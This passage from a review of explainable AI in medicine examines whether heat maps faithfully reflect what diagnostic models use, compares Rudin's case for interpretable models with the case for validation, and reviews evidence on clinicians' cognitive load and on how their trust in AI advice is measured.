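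Clinicians' ratings depend heavily on what the researchers ask. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of chest X-rays and found that 93 were at least partly on the lungs or chest, which is an easy criterion to meet on a chest X-ray. All 100 came from cases the software had classified correctly, yet nine showed visible attention to irrelevant marks. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five heat maps for a muscle disease, and none agreed that the maps were specific.

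All of these studies measure plausibility. If a map misses the tumour, the method may have misrepresented what the model used, or it may have correctly shown that the model used something else. A good overlap score is also ambiguous, because a map can cover a tumour that the model ignored.

### Tests that alter the image

Researchers can test faithfulness directly by changing the input and measuring how the model's output changes. In a deletion test, they hide the parts of the scan that the heat map ranks highest, a few at a time. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly. In an insertion test, they start from an empty image and restore the highest-ranked parts first. Confidence should then rise quickly if the map is faithful.

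Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on seven methods for explaining a model that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. They hid parts of the scans in different ways, including painting them black and removing them from the network's calculation, a technique called attention masking. The table gives the area under the confidence curve in the deletion test for four of the methods, where a lower score means a more faithful map.

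| Order in which parts were hidden | Painted black | Removed from the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

The maps did hardly better than a random order with black paint, but all four clearly beat it with attention masking. A scan with black squares resembles nothing in the training data, which is probably why the model's confidence drops wherever the squares are. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the sounder method, and if they are right, the best heat maps contain real information about the model. But a developer could make the same map look informative or worthless by choosing the test.

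The study also shows that looking at an explanation reveals little about whether it is true to the model. In a malignant scan shown in the paper, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' test scores differed widely. The main limitation is that the model classified only 57% of scans correctly, and the methods may rank differently on a stronger model.

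### Whether explanations reveal misleading cues

A model can reach the right answer through a feature that has nothing to do with the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists examples from medical imaging, including the make of the MRI scanner, chest drains on X-rays and surgeons' ink marks on skin. Finding such cues is perhaps the most practical use for a faithful explanation, because a model that relies on them may fail at another hospital.

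Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting cues in the training images. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other images switched the model's answer to the group trained with that cue more than 85% of the time. Because they knew what the model had learned, they could check the explanations against it.

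Heat maps and concept-based methods could reveal the tag when the user already suspected it and chose images containing it. They did worse with a blurred background, which is hard to see. When the user did not know about the cue and looked only at ordinary images, no method reliably separated the faulty models from sound ones. The heat maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that did not use it.

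The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model for use. Without a warning about possible cues, none of the explanations helped them notice the problem. With a warning, only the concept-based method helped, and only for visible cues. The participants judged software that identifies dog breeds, so the result may not apply to radiologists, who know what should not matter in a scan. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

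Developers have had more success than these volunteers. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes methods that sort explanations for many images at once and look for unusual groups, which can reveal misleading cues. The researchers applied these methods to four medical tasks. A well-known example of such a cue is the sticking plaster, which appears mostly beside harmless moles, so a model learns to treat it as a sign that the mole is benign. A developer with thousands of explanations can notice a pattern that a clinician with only one could not. Other researchers now look for the cue inside the network. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), nobody had previously identified the internal parts responsible for such a shortcut in a medical vision transformer.

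### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible. The argument depends on three claims: post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful, partial faithfulness is not good enough when the stakes are high, and an interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists.

The claim about faithfulness rests partly on logic, because an explanation that captured everything the model computes could replace the model. Rudin's best example is COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of using race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. This argument is weaker against SHAP, which does not try to imitate the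 whole model. SHAP's contributions can be an exactly correct summary of one output and still hide how inputs interact, as in the example of lactate and heart rate. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Rudin rejects partly faithful explanations because a method that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. Heat maps also show only which parts of an image the network uses, not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same picture look almost the same. These weaknesses are serious if a clinician uses the explanation to decide about one patient, but they matter less to a developer looking for patterns across hundreds.

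The claim about accuracy is the easiest to test, and the answer varies with the data. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and earlier offences predicted reoffending in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a simple stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Sepsis scores use similar data, so a hospital could reasonably ask a vendor whether a points score would do as well. However, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that interpretable models often lack the capacity for complex images such as scans, although Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

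Simple models also have fewer entries where mistakes like the mistyped lactate can occur. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% of forms with five items. Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build. One of Rudin's proposals would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes uses where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require vendors to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

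### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share many of Rudin's doubts but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make software safe. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, explanations can be useful in aggregate but not for one patient, because the user often has only intuition to judge whether an explanation makes sense.

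Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They point out that a post-hoc explanation comes from a second algorithm fitted to the first one's outputs, so the reasons it gives may not be the actual ones. A clinician who accepts those reasons gains what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression of having understood. The explanation may also change greatly when a few pixels change. Requiring explanations would push developers towards models that are easier to approximate, which could reduce accuracy in fields such as imaging and genetics. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to rely more on clinical trials that test how software performs with its users. Doctors already prescribe drugs on the basis of trials, often without knowing the details, because they trust the approval process.

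Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If software helped decide which patients with kidney damage received scarce dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, so that everyone could know the rules in advance.

The deletion tests and the planted cues support their doubts about heat maps. Their description fits SHAP less well, because for some models SHAP calculates contributions directly from the model, without fitting a second one. Validation can also miss a model's reliance on misleading cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same cues as the training data, so accuracy looks high even when the model has learned the wrong thing. Testing at another hospital exposes a cue such as a local printed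 tag. It may not expose a model that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, because hospitals everywhere use these drains. Such a model would do well in the test but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

### What the defenders reply

Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can demand both validation and explanation rather than choosing between them. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, so it helps to discard an implausible model before a trial begins. They also argue that the objection about individual patients applies only to certain kinds of data. A highlighted patch of pixels is ambiguous, but "glucose" in a health record has a clear meaning, and a clinician can ask whether it should matter for this patient. The sepsis example supports this point, although a sensible-looking list can still be unfaithful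 to the model.

The argument that explanations help find errors has the best evidence, at least for developers and auditors, and is also largely accepted. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The remaining disagreement is about whether to show explanations to a clinician treating an individual patient.

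*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also defends that use. It argues that people rely on human experts' reasons even though these often don't match how the experts reached a judgement, and that scientific models can be useful although they are literally false. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps clinicians predict how the software will behave. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions, and better at overruling wrong advice, with heat maps than with the AI's prediction alone. This is the right comparison, and it shows that imperfect explanations can help in some settings. But the average gain in Haag's meta-analysis was very small, and better decisions in one experiment don't show that the maps were faithful to the model.

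Faithfulness matters more for accountability. After a patient has come to harm, investigators need to know what the software actually used. A faithful list would lead them to the mistyped lactate, whereas an unfaithful one could lead them to the wrong cause, which is what Babic and colleagues fear. Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians can justify a decision by combining an explanation with information about the software's design, training data and reliability. They concede that a justification that differs from the real reason is a poor guide to action, because removing the stated reason would not change the decision.

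The argument from consent also depends on the explanation being true to the model, because an invented reason does not tell a patient the grounds for the diagnosis. In the dementia study that Hildt describes, three neural networks graded brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. The researchers explained the results with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case. The brain regions it marked as important overlapped only partly between the networks. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have misidentified some of them. Either way, the reason a patient hears for a diagnosis of early Alzheimer's disease could depend on which network the clinic bought.

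## Cognitive load: whether explanations save or cost effort

The second premise, that clinicians can understand explanations without too much effort, holds for some displays but not others. In two small experiments with images of the eye, explanations saved ophthalmologists time. In a breast cancer experiment, explanations made no clear difference to mental demand, and one kind raised stress. Hardly any studies have measured the effort of checking AI advice, which explanations should reduce.

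### Three kinds of load

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. *Transforming clinical reasoning* (Greengrass, 2026) puts its capacity at four or five items, which fade within 10 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. The ImmunoScore's list of eleven measurements exceeds that limit, but a doctor can cope by grouping several of them into a familiar pattern, such as the fast breathing and low blood pressure of a patient in shock, or by looking back at the screen.

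Cognitive load theory divides the demand on working memory into three parts. *Intrinsic load* comes from the difficulty of the task. A doctor with a feverish, breathless patient has to weigh sepsis, pneumonia and a clot in the lung against the same findings, however clearly the screen presents them. *Extraneous load* comes from irrelevant or badly presented information, as when the doctor has to open three tabs to find out when staff last measured lactate. *Germane load* is the effort of building and refining schemas, the patterns in long-term memory that let experts recognise a disease quickly. A trainee who makes the effort to work out why a patient with sepsis can have a low temperature should recognise the next such case more easily. Greengrass notes that some later versions of the theory count germane load as part of intrinsic load.

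An explanation can both reduce and add to cognitive load. The ImmunoScore's list reduces extraneous load by putting the measurements and their times in one place, but it also adds some because the doctor has to read it and work out what "lowering risk" means.

Lower load is not always better. Greengrass sees an advantage in AI taking over much of the germane effort of diagnosis, but also holds that people keep refining their schemas through new experience. A doctor who regularly receives a finished answer may therefore get too little practice to notice when the answer is wrong. Low load can also mean that the doctor has stopped checking. Very high load is dangerous too, partly because hurried clinicians may follow advice without examining it. A good explanation would spare the doctor the work of searching for information but still leave them to reason about the case.

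### How researchers measure load

The most widely accepted questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which the US space agency developed for aviation. After a task, the user rates six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each scale usually runs from 0 to 100, and the performance scale is reversed, so 0 means very good performance.

Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, describe two ways of scoring it. The raw score is the average of the ratings. For the weighted score, the user also judges how much each scale contributed to the workload. In the standard procedure, the user goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the more important one in each. The number of picks is the scale's weight. Suppose a doctor gives these answers after reviewing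 a sepsis alert:

| Scale | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |

The raw score is 240 ÷ 6 = 40. The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, or 835 ÷ 15 = 55.7. If researchers leave out physical demand, as Said and colleagues did because their tasks needed no physical effort, the raw score becomes 47. The doctor's experience is the same in all three cases, so scores from studies that used different versions are hard to compare.

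Said and colleagues tested the five-scale version on 1,160 questionnaires that anaesthesia and intensive care staff filled in after interpreting patient data on a screen. Scores rose when the researchers distracted staff with sums, and fell when staff answered correctly or felt confident, as expected of a workload measure. The link with confidence is also a weakness, because an explanation that merely reassures a clinician could lower the score without making the task easier. The questionnaire also relies on memory and does not separate useful effort from wasted effort.

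Task time is objective and easy to record, but it is hard to interpret. An extra 20 seconds may mean that the clinician is confused or is catching an error, and a short time may mean that the clinician skipped the explanation.

Eye trackers record fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explain that many fixations may indicate uncertainty or trouble finding a feature, and long ones may indicate trouble understanding it. They cite an earlier experiment, without AI, in which experts diagnosed skin images faster and with fewer fixations than less experienced readers. But fixations can also reflect interest. An explanation also adds more to look at, so the number of fixations may rise even if the diagnosis becomes easier.

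Pupils widen slightly with mental effort, and Said and colleagues list pupil diameter, heart rate and blinking among the physiological measures of workload. But pupils also respond to light, so a bright heat map on a dark scan could change their size regardless of effort. At best, pupil size indicates how hard someone is thinking, not whether they are thinking about the patient or the software.

### Note-writing tools

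*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) gives the fullest answer to whether AI support lowers cognitive load at all, apart from what explanations add. Gong, Bang and Lee searched four databases for studies that measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires, and found 21, with 2,885 participants in seven countries.

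Of the 21 studies, thirteen tested tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and only three tested decision support. Another three tested AI for radiology, one tested a language model that drafts replies to patients' messages, and one tested an app that treats burnout in nurses.

Gong and colleagues calculated six pooled effects, all meant to describe note-writing tools. A negative number means load, exhaustion or time fell, and an odds ratio below 1 means burnout became less common. The certainty ratings follow GRADE, a standard scheme for judging how reliable an estimate is.

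| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 standard deviations | −3.64 to 1.07 | Very low |
| Time pressure | 2 | −1.46 standard deviations | −2.81 to −0.11 | Low |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 standard deviations | −2.16 to −0.42 | Moderate |
| Time spent on notes | 2 | −0.24 standard deviations | −1.10 to 0.61 | Low |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | −0.35 points on a 0 to 4 scale | −0.58 to −0.12 | Low |
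| Burnout | 3 | Odds ratio of 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 | Low |

The effects on workload are large, and their confidence intervals are wide mostly because Gong and colleagues used a conservative correction. With only two studies, this correction makes an interval about 6.5 times as wide as the conventional one. The conventional interval for mental demand would run from −1.65 to −0.93, which excludes zero.

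A bigger problem is that both studies behind the three workload estimates had no control group and compared volunteers before and after they started using the same product, Abridge. The volunteers probably expected the tool to help, and they knew when they were using it. Sutter Health, which ran one of the studies, is also an investor in Abridge. In their text, Gong and colleagues rate the overall evidence that note-writing tools reduce workload as moderate, but only one of the three workload estimates in their table has that rating.

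The estimates for exhaustion and burnout may not carry over to other hospitals. Gong and colleagues' prediction interval for burnout, which gives the range of effects that might occur in a new hospital, runs from a 94% fall in the odds to nearly a fourfold rise. The exhaustion estimate also includes the message-drafting tool, although the review's rules required keeping different kinds of tool separate.

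Randomised trials give better evidence. In the largest one in the review, 238 physicians in 14 specialties used one of two note-writing tools or continued as before. Task load fell significantly with both tools, by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla, but only Nabla significantly reduced the time physicians spent on notes, by 9.5%. A tool can evidently make work feel easier without saving much time, so a hospital that measured only time would have missed most of DAX Copilot's benefit.

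### Decision support

The results for decision support are less encouraging. In a paediatric emergency department, the average workload rating from 40 clinicians and nurses rose from 43 to 57 after the hospital introduced an AI sepsis alert. Radiologists using software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans reported no significant change in workload, but their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, at least for complex cases.

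Two simulations gave better results. Among 44 doctors and nurses who managed massive blood transfusions, average workload was 57.1 with a decision support tool and 64.5 with paper. The other tested a mobile app with 32 paediatric doctors. The app roughly halved mental demand, from 11.8 to 6.34, according to one of the review's tables, but did not lower mental workload according to the review's discussion section. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for both decision support and imaging AI.

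The difference between a note-writing tool and a sepsis alert may lie in whether the tool replaces existing work. Doctors have to write a note after every consultation, so a draft replaces work they would have done anyway, and they can check it against a conversation they have just had. The transfusion tool likewise replaced a paper aid. A sepsis alert adds a new task, often about a patient the doctor was not thinking about at the time.

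*Verification burden* is the effort of checking an AI output before acting on it. Gong and colleagues suspect that it explains why alerts and image markers increase workload, citing the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". When automation does a task, a person still has to supervise it, and people are bad at sustaining the attention this requires. Polished text makes supervision harder because people scrutinize fluent writing less. The explanation is plausible, but none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with a validated instrument. Workload could therefore be lower with note-writing tools because the drafts are easy to check or because clinicians don't check them carefully. Researchers could distinguish these causes by planting errors in drafts and recording how long clinicians spend checking and what share of the errors they find.

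Some tools give clinicians information before the task begins. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 131 practitioners in nine talking-therapy services of England's National Health Service. Some of their patients had referred themselves through a chatbot, Limbic Access, which asks about symptoms, infers the most likely problems and sends the practitioner a structured report with the patient's risk level and questionnaire scores. Other patients came through a general practitioner, by telephone or by other routes, often with little more than a few lines of free text.

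On a scale from 0 to 6, the practitioners rated their cognitive load during assessments at 3.5 with the chatbot's report and 3.9 without it. Mental demand, hurry and negative feelings fell, but the rating for how hard they had to work did not change significantly. The 0.4-point difference is modest, and its cause is uncertain. Patients were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot, and those who chose it may have had simpler problems. Practitioners gave both ratings from memory in the same survey, and they knew which rating was for assessments with the chatbot's report. Some of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the chatbot. Even if the difference is real, much of it may come from having organised notes in advance, which a good paper form might also provide.

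In breast cancer screening, AI has saved radiologists much more work by removing scans than by explaining its results, because a scan that is filtered out takes them no effort to read. Borra and colleagues describe a large study in which AI reduced radiologists' workload by about 44%, mainly by filtering out low-risk scans. "Workload" here means the amount of reading, not how hard each scan is to read.

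Better interfaces can also save effort. *Does artificial intelligence enhance physician interpretation of optical coherence tomography* used eye tracking to compare two versions of software for viewing scans from inside the arteries of the heart. Both inexperienced and experienced physicians viewed the scans more efficiently with the newer version, which had AI features. Experienced physicians did not do worse without the extra information they were used to, a possibility the researchers had considered. The newer version also had a simpler layout, so the AI may explain only part of the improvement.

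### What the explanation itself adds

Two experiments in ophthalmology gave clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation, and in both the explanation saved time.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They worked without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation that marked the suspicious regions. They decided significantly faster with the explanation than in either other condition, both for healthy eyes and for eyes with mild or moderate disease. Overall accuracy rose with the AI's prediction, and only slightly more with the explanation.

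The other experiment, *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, used microscope images of the cornea, in which a fungal infection can be hard to see. Novice ophthalmologists took longer per image with the AI's prediction than without it, perhaps because they stopped to check it. When they also had maps showing what had influenced the prediction, they were significantly faster than with the prediction alone. They were still slower than when unaided, but not significantly. More experienced ophthalmologists showed the same pattern, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

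Both experiments used images in which the signs of disease may occupy only a small area. A mark on the right spot saves the reader from searching for it, and the reader can see at a glance whether the spot looks abnormal. The results may not extend to explanations that need interpretation. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines ophthalmologists' diagnostic and treatment work more broadly, including how explanations affect efficiency, accuracy and fit with existing routines.

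More detailed AI explanations did not save clinicians effort in a breast cancer experiment. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The first round had no AI, and the second gave only the AI's diagnosis. Later rounds added the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. Each round had ten images, after which the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales.

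| What the software showed | Change in mental demand | Change in stress |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and probabilities | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| The same, with confidence areas | −0.11 | +0.21 |

The changes are relative to the diagnosis alone. Only the 0.39 rise in stress was statistically significant (p = 0.015). This finding is weak because, across six comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the comparisons were independent. All the clinicians also completed the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the explanations. The safest reading is that the extra detail neither raised nor lowered mental demand by much.

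The same experiment shows why longer times are hard to interpret. The clinicians spent about 50% longer on images for which the software displayed a probability below 90% than on images with no probability. Rezaeian and colleagues interpret this as caution, which would be a sensible use of time. But images that are difficult for the software are probably difficult for people too, so the clinicians might have slowed down even without seeing the probability.

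### Comparing one form with another

Rezaeian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Herm that compared types of explanation for chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and found that the type affected cognitive load. They also cite research by Wang and colleagues that found no significant difference in load between people who received explanations and those who received only the AI's output. The two findings are compatible, since some types of explanation could add effort while others save it.

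In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed shadows and other abnormalities in the lungs, which might be early cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. Each doctor worked through 40 cases. For each case, the doctor read the patient's records for up to 90 seconds, saw a diagnosis from a conversational AI, examined its explanation and chose one of three answers.

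The explanations came in four forms: a decision tree that branched from one criterion to the next, a flowchart of the steps and causes that led to the diagnosis, a table that set the features side by side, and the full passage with the key evidence highlighted. In half of the cases, the researchers had the AI give wrong diagnoses more often.

| Form | Correct diagnoses | Time, more reliable AI | Time, less reliable AI | Load score | Trust, out of 5 |
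|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 79 s | 107 s | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Table | 96.8% | 85 s | 91 s | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 87 s | 96 s | 7.92 | 4.17 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 99 s | 113 s | 8.35 | 3.53 |

Load, time and trust differed significantly between the forms, but accuracy did not. The accuracy gap between the best and worst forms was about 4 answers out of 220. Nearly every answer was correct, which left little room for any form to help, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether an easier explanation leads to better diagnoses on hard cases.

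Eight doctors preferred highlighted text, which had the second-highest load score, while five preferred the decision tree, which had the lowest. The eight found highlighted text familiar and liked having the full context. Asking clinicians which explanation they want would therefore tell a developer something about their habits, but not which explanation is easiest to use.

The decision tree was the fastest form when the AI was more reliable, but it took 28 seconds longer when the AI was less reliable, compared with only 6 seconds longer for the table. Perhaps the tree led doctors to check each branch once they had seen the AI make mistakes, or perhaps it was hard to compare with the records when its conclusion was wrong. Chu and colleagues suggest that the extra time reflects checking. Self-rated load did not rise with the time, so either the checking felt easy or the questionnaire did not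 capture the effort.

The experiment had no condition in which doctors received the diagnosis without an explanation, so its results can rank the four forms of explanation but not show whether even the decision tree saved effort.

Eye tracking gives some idea of where clinicians spend their effort. In a study that used it, Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 skin images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with an explanation as well. The explanation named features that dermatologists themselves look for and marked where they were. Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations, but individual results varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The explanations always came second, so part of the gain might come from seeing the images again.

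The dermatologists made more fixations when lesions were complex and when they disagreed with the AI, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as higher cognitive load. If so, the extra load was useful, since a second look is most valuable when the clinician and the AI disagree. A display that kept fixations low in every case would be easier to use but might be worse for patients.

### Whether clinicians understand what they read

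Clinicians can read an explanation quickly and still misunderstand it. Borra and colleagues report that in usability studies of breast cancer software, clinicians working under realistic time limits often found explanations difficult to interpret. *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology* describes a test of a cancer-imaging platform in which respondents agreed in 52% of 65 responses that AI would make diagnosis, evaluation or reporting faster, but in only 41% that they could clearly explain the AI's findings to patients. Clinicians can therefore expect AI to save time without feeling that they understand it well.

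A false sense of understanding is more dangerous than difficulty that clinicians notice. In the neurology experiment that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. Surveys show that most ophthalmologists, who work with AI outputs for retinal scans, are modest about their understanding of AI in general. In *Global perspectives of ophthalmologists on artificial intelligence adoption in clinical practice*, only 5.9% felt very confident that they understood how developers build and validate AI, while 66.7% were not very confident or not confident at all.

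In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 clinicians, including 20 ophthalmic specialists and practitioners, about AI analyses of retinal scans. The clinicians generally agreed that they lacked knowledge about working with AI, and they wanted more training. When the AI was wrong about a complex case, explanations appropriately lowered experienced clinicians' trust, but less experienced clinicians had mixed reactions. This suggests that understanding an explanation depends on knowing the disease as well as the software.

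Clinicians who admit to knowing little about AI may still be overconfident about a particular output. An ophthalmologist, for example, may feel sure of what a red patch on a scan means without understanding neural networks. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to ask clinicians how well they understood an explanation and then test them, for example by having them predict how the software's output would change if one feature of the scan were different.

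### When an explanation replaces work

Reading an explanation takes time in every case, but it saves time only in cases where it shortens the check. It therefore saves time overall if

share of cases in which it shortens the check × time saved in each of them > time to read it

The best available figures for reading time come from only two clinicians. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, they thought aloud while examining explanations of predictions about whether patients needed hospital care. Each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and more than 30 seconds on an AraucanaXAI explanation. If a SHAP explanation saves two minutes whenever it helps, it has to help in about one case in seven to make up for the time spent reading it.

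The time needed to read a sepsis monitor's explanations seems manageable. At 17 seconds each, reading explanations for all 1,895 flags in the test of Bayesian Health's monitor would take about nine hours. That is nearly two and a half minutes for each of the 221 flags that came close to the onset of sepsis, less time than it takes to examine a patient. This estimate excludes the effect of the interruption, which the flag causes with or without an explanation.

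How much time an explanation saves depends on what the doctor would have done without it. If the doctor would have searched the whole record for the reason behind a flag, a list that names the breathing rate and shows when staff measured it replaces most of that search. A doctor who fully examines every flagged patient saves no time and has one more thing to read. For a doctor who would have accepted or dismissed the flag without looking, any check is extra work. Some designs deliberately force that work although it takes time. It may be well worth doing, but hospitals that judge explanations only by minutes saved would count it as a failure.

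An explanation is most likely to save clinicians effort when it points to something they would otherwise have to find and can verify quickly, like a lesion on a retinal photograph. It tends to add work when it gives them new material to interpret, like a flowchart of the software's steps. Developers therefore have reason to show the location or measurement first and provide the rest on request.

When software marks a lesion, it saves the clinician a search but also deprives trainees of practice, because they learn to find lesions by looking for them. An ophthalmologist who has examined thousands of retinas loses little. Most studies of note-writing tools followed clinicians for only 8 to 12 weeks, and several of the decision support experiments lasted a single session, which is far too short to detect a loss of skill. Gong and colleagues call for studies that last more than a year.

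## Trust in AI advice: how it is measured and what moves it

There is only weak support for the third premise, that understanding an explanation brings a clinician's trust into line with the reliability of the advice. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, found that explainability affected health professionals' trust about six times as much as the AI's stated accuracy did. In a smaller experiment with working software, explanations did not raise trust. Most other researchers asked how much clinicians trusted the software without establishing how much trust it deserved, so their results cannot show whether explanations brought trust closer to the right level.

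### What trust questionnaires ask

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers often measure a related attitude instead. The table shows how these attitudes differ for a doctor using a sepsis monitor.

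| Attitude | Question to the doctor | Why the answer can differ from trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | Do you expect its warnings to be right? | – |
| Confidence in one's own decision | How sure are you that this patient has sepsis? | The doctor may be sure because the monitor is obviously wrong |
| Intention to use | Would you use it next month? | The hospital may require it |
| Perceived usefulness | Does it help you in your work? | A monitor with many false alarms may still catch cases the doctor would miss |

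Several studies in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues do not keep these distinctions. One used 13 radiologists' confidence in their readings of knee images as a measure of trust. The largest, with 295 physicians in Taiwan, compared their intention to use AI with and without explanations. Physicians who found the results more explainable were also more inclined to trust and adopt the software. This correlation between two opinions does not show that explanations caused the trust.

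The same mixing occurs outside that review. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) divides trust into technical competence, reliability and personal attachment, and its measure of attachment includes a statement that the model was easy to use. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), professionals who treat cardiac risk rated their trust in AI summaries at 4.27 out of 5. Those who trusted the summaries more also tended to be more confident in their final plan for the patient (correlation 0.46). The paper takes this as a sign that reliance rose with trust, but neither rating measures how the professionals used the summaries.

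The wording of a question can also bias the answer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected the trust questions from the studies they reviewed, and several ask whether the explanation or application increased the clinician's trust. To answer such a question about an explanation, clinicians have to guess how much they would have trusted the same software without one. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust.

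Researchers can easily measure trust separately from the desire to use a system. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) used one questionnaire for trust and another for usability, which includes wanting to use the system often.

### Reasoned trust, felt trust and calibration

*Cognition-based trust* rests on a judgement of how clear and competent the software is, while *affect-based trust* comes from feelings and past experience. A doctor who has read a sepsis monitor's validation study may have the first kind, and a colleague who remembers it catching a case everyone else had missed may have the second. All ten studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review measured cognition-based trust, but only two also looked at affect-based trust. If clinicians' trust in an AI depends mostly on feelings, the other eight studies did not measure its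 main source.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) instead divides trust into *intrinsic trust*, which arises when the AI's reasoning matches what the clinician expects, and *extrinsic trust*, which comes from evidence of how well the AI performs. Explanations contribute mainly to intrinsic trust, which is a weakness because a plausible explanation can accompany wrong advice, as in the mistyped lactate example.

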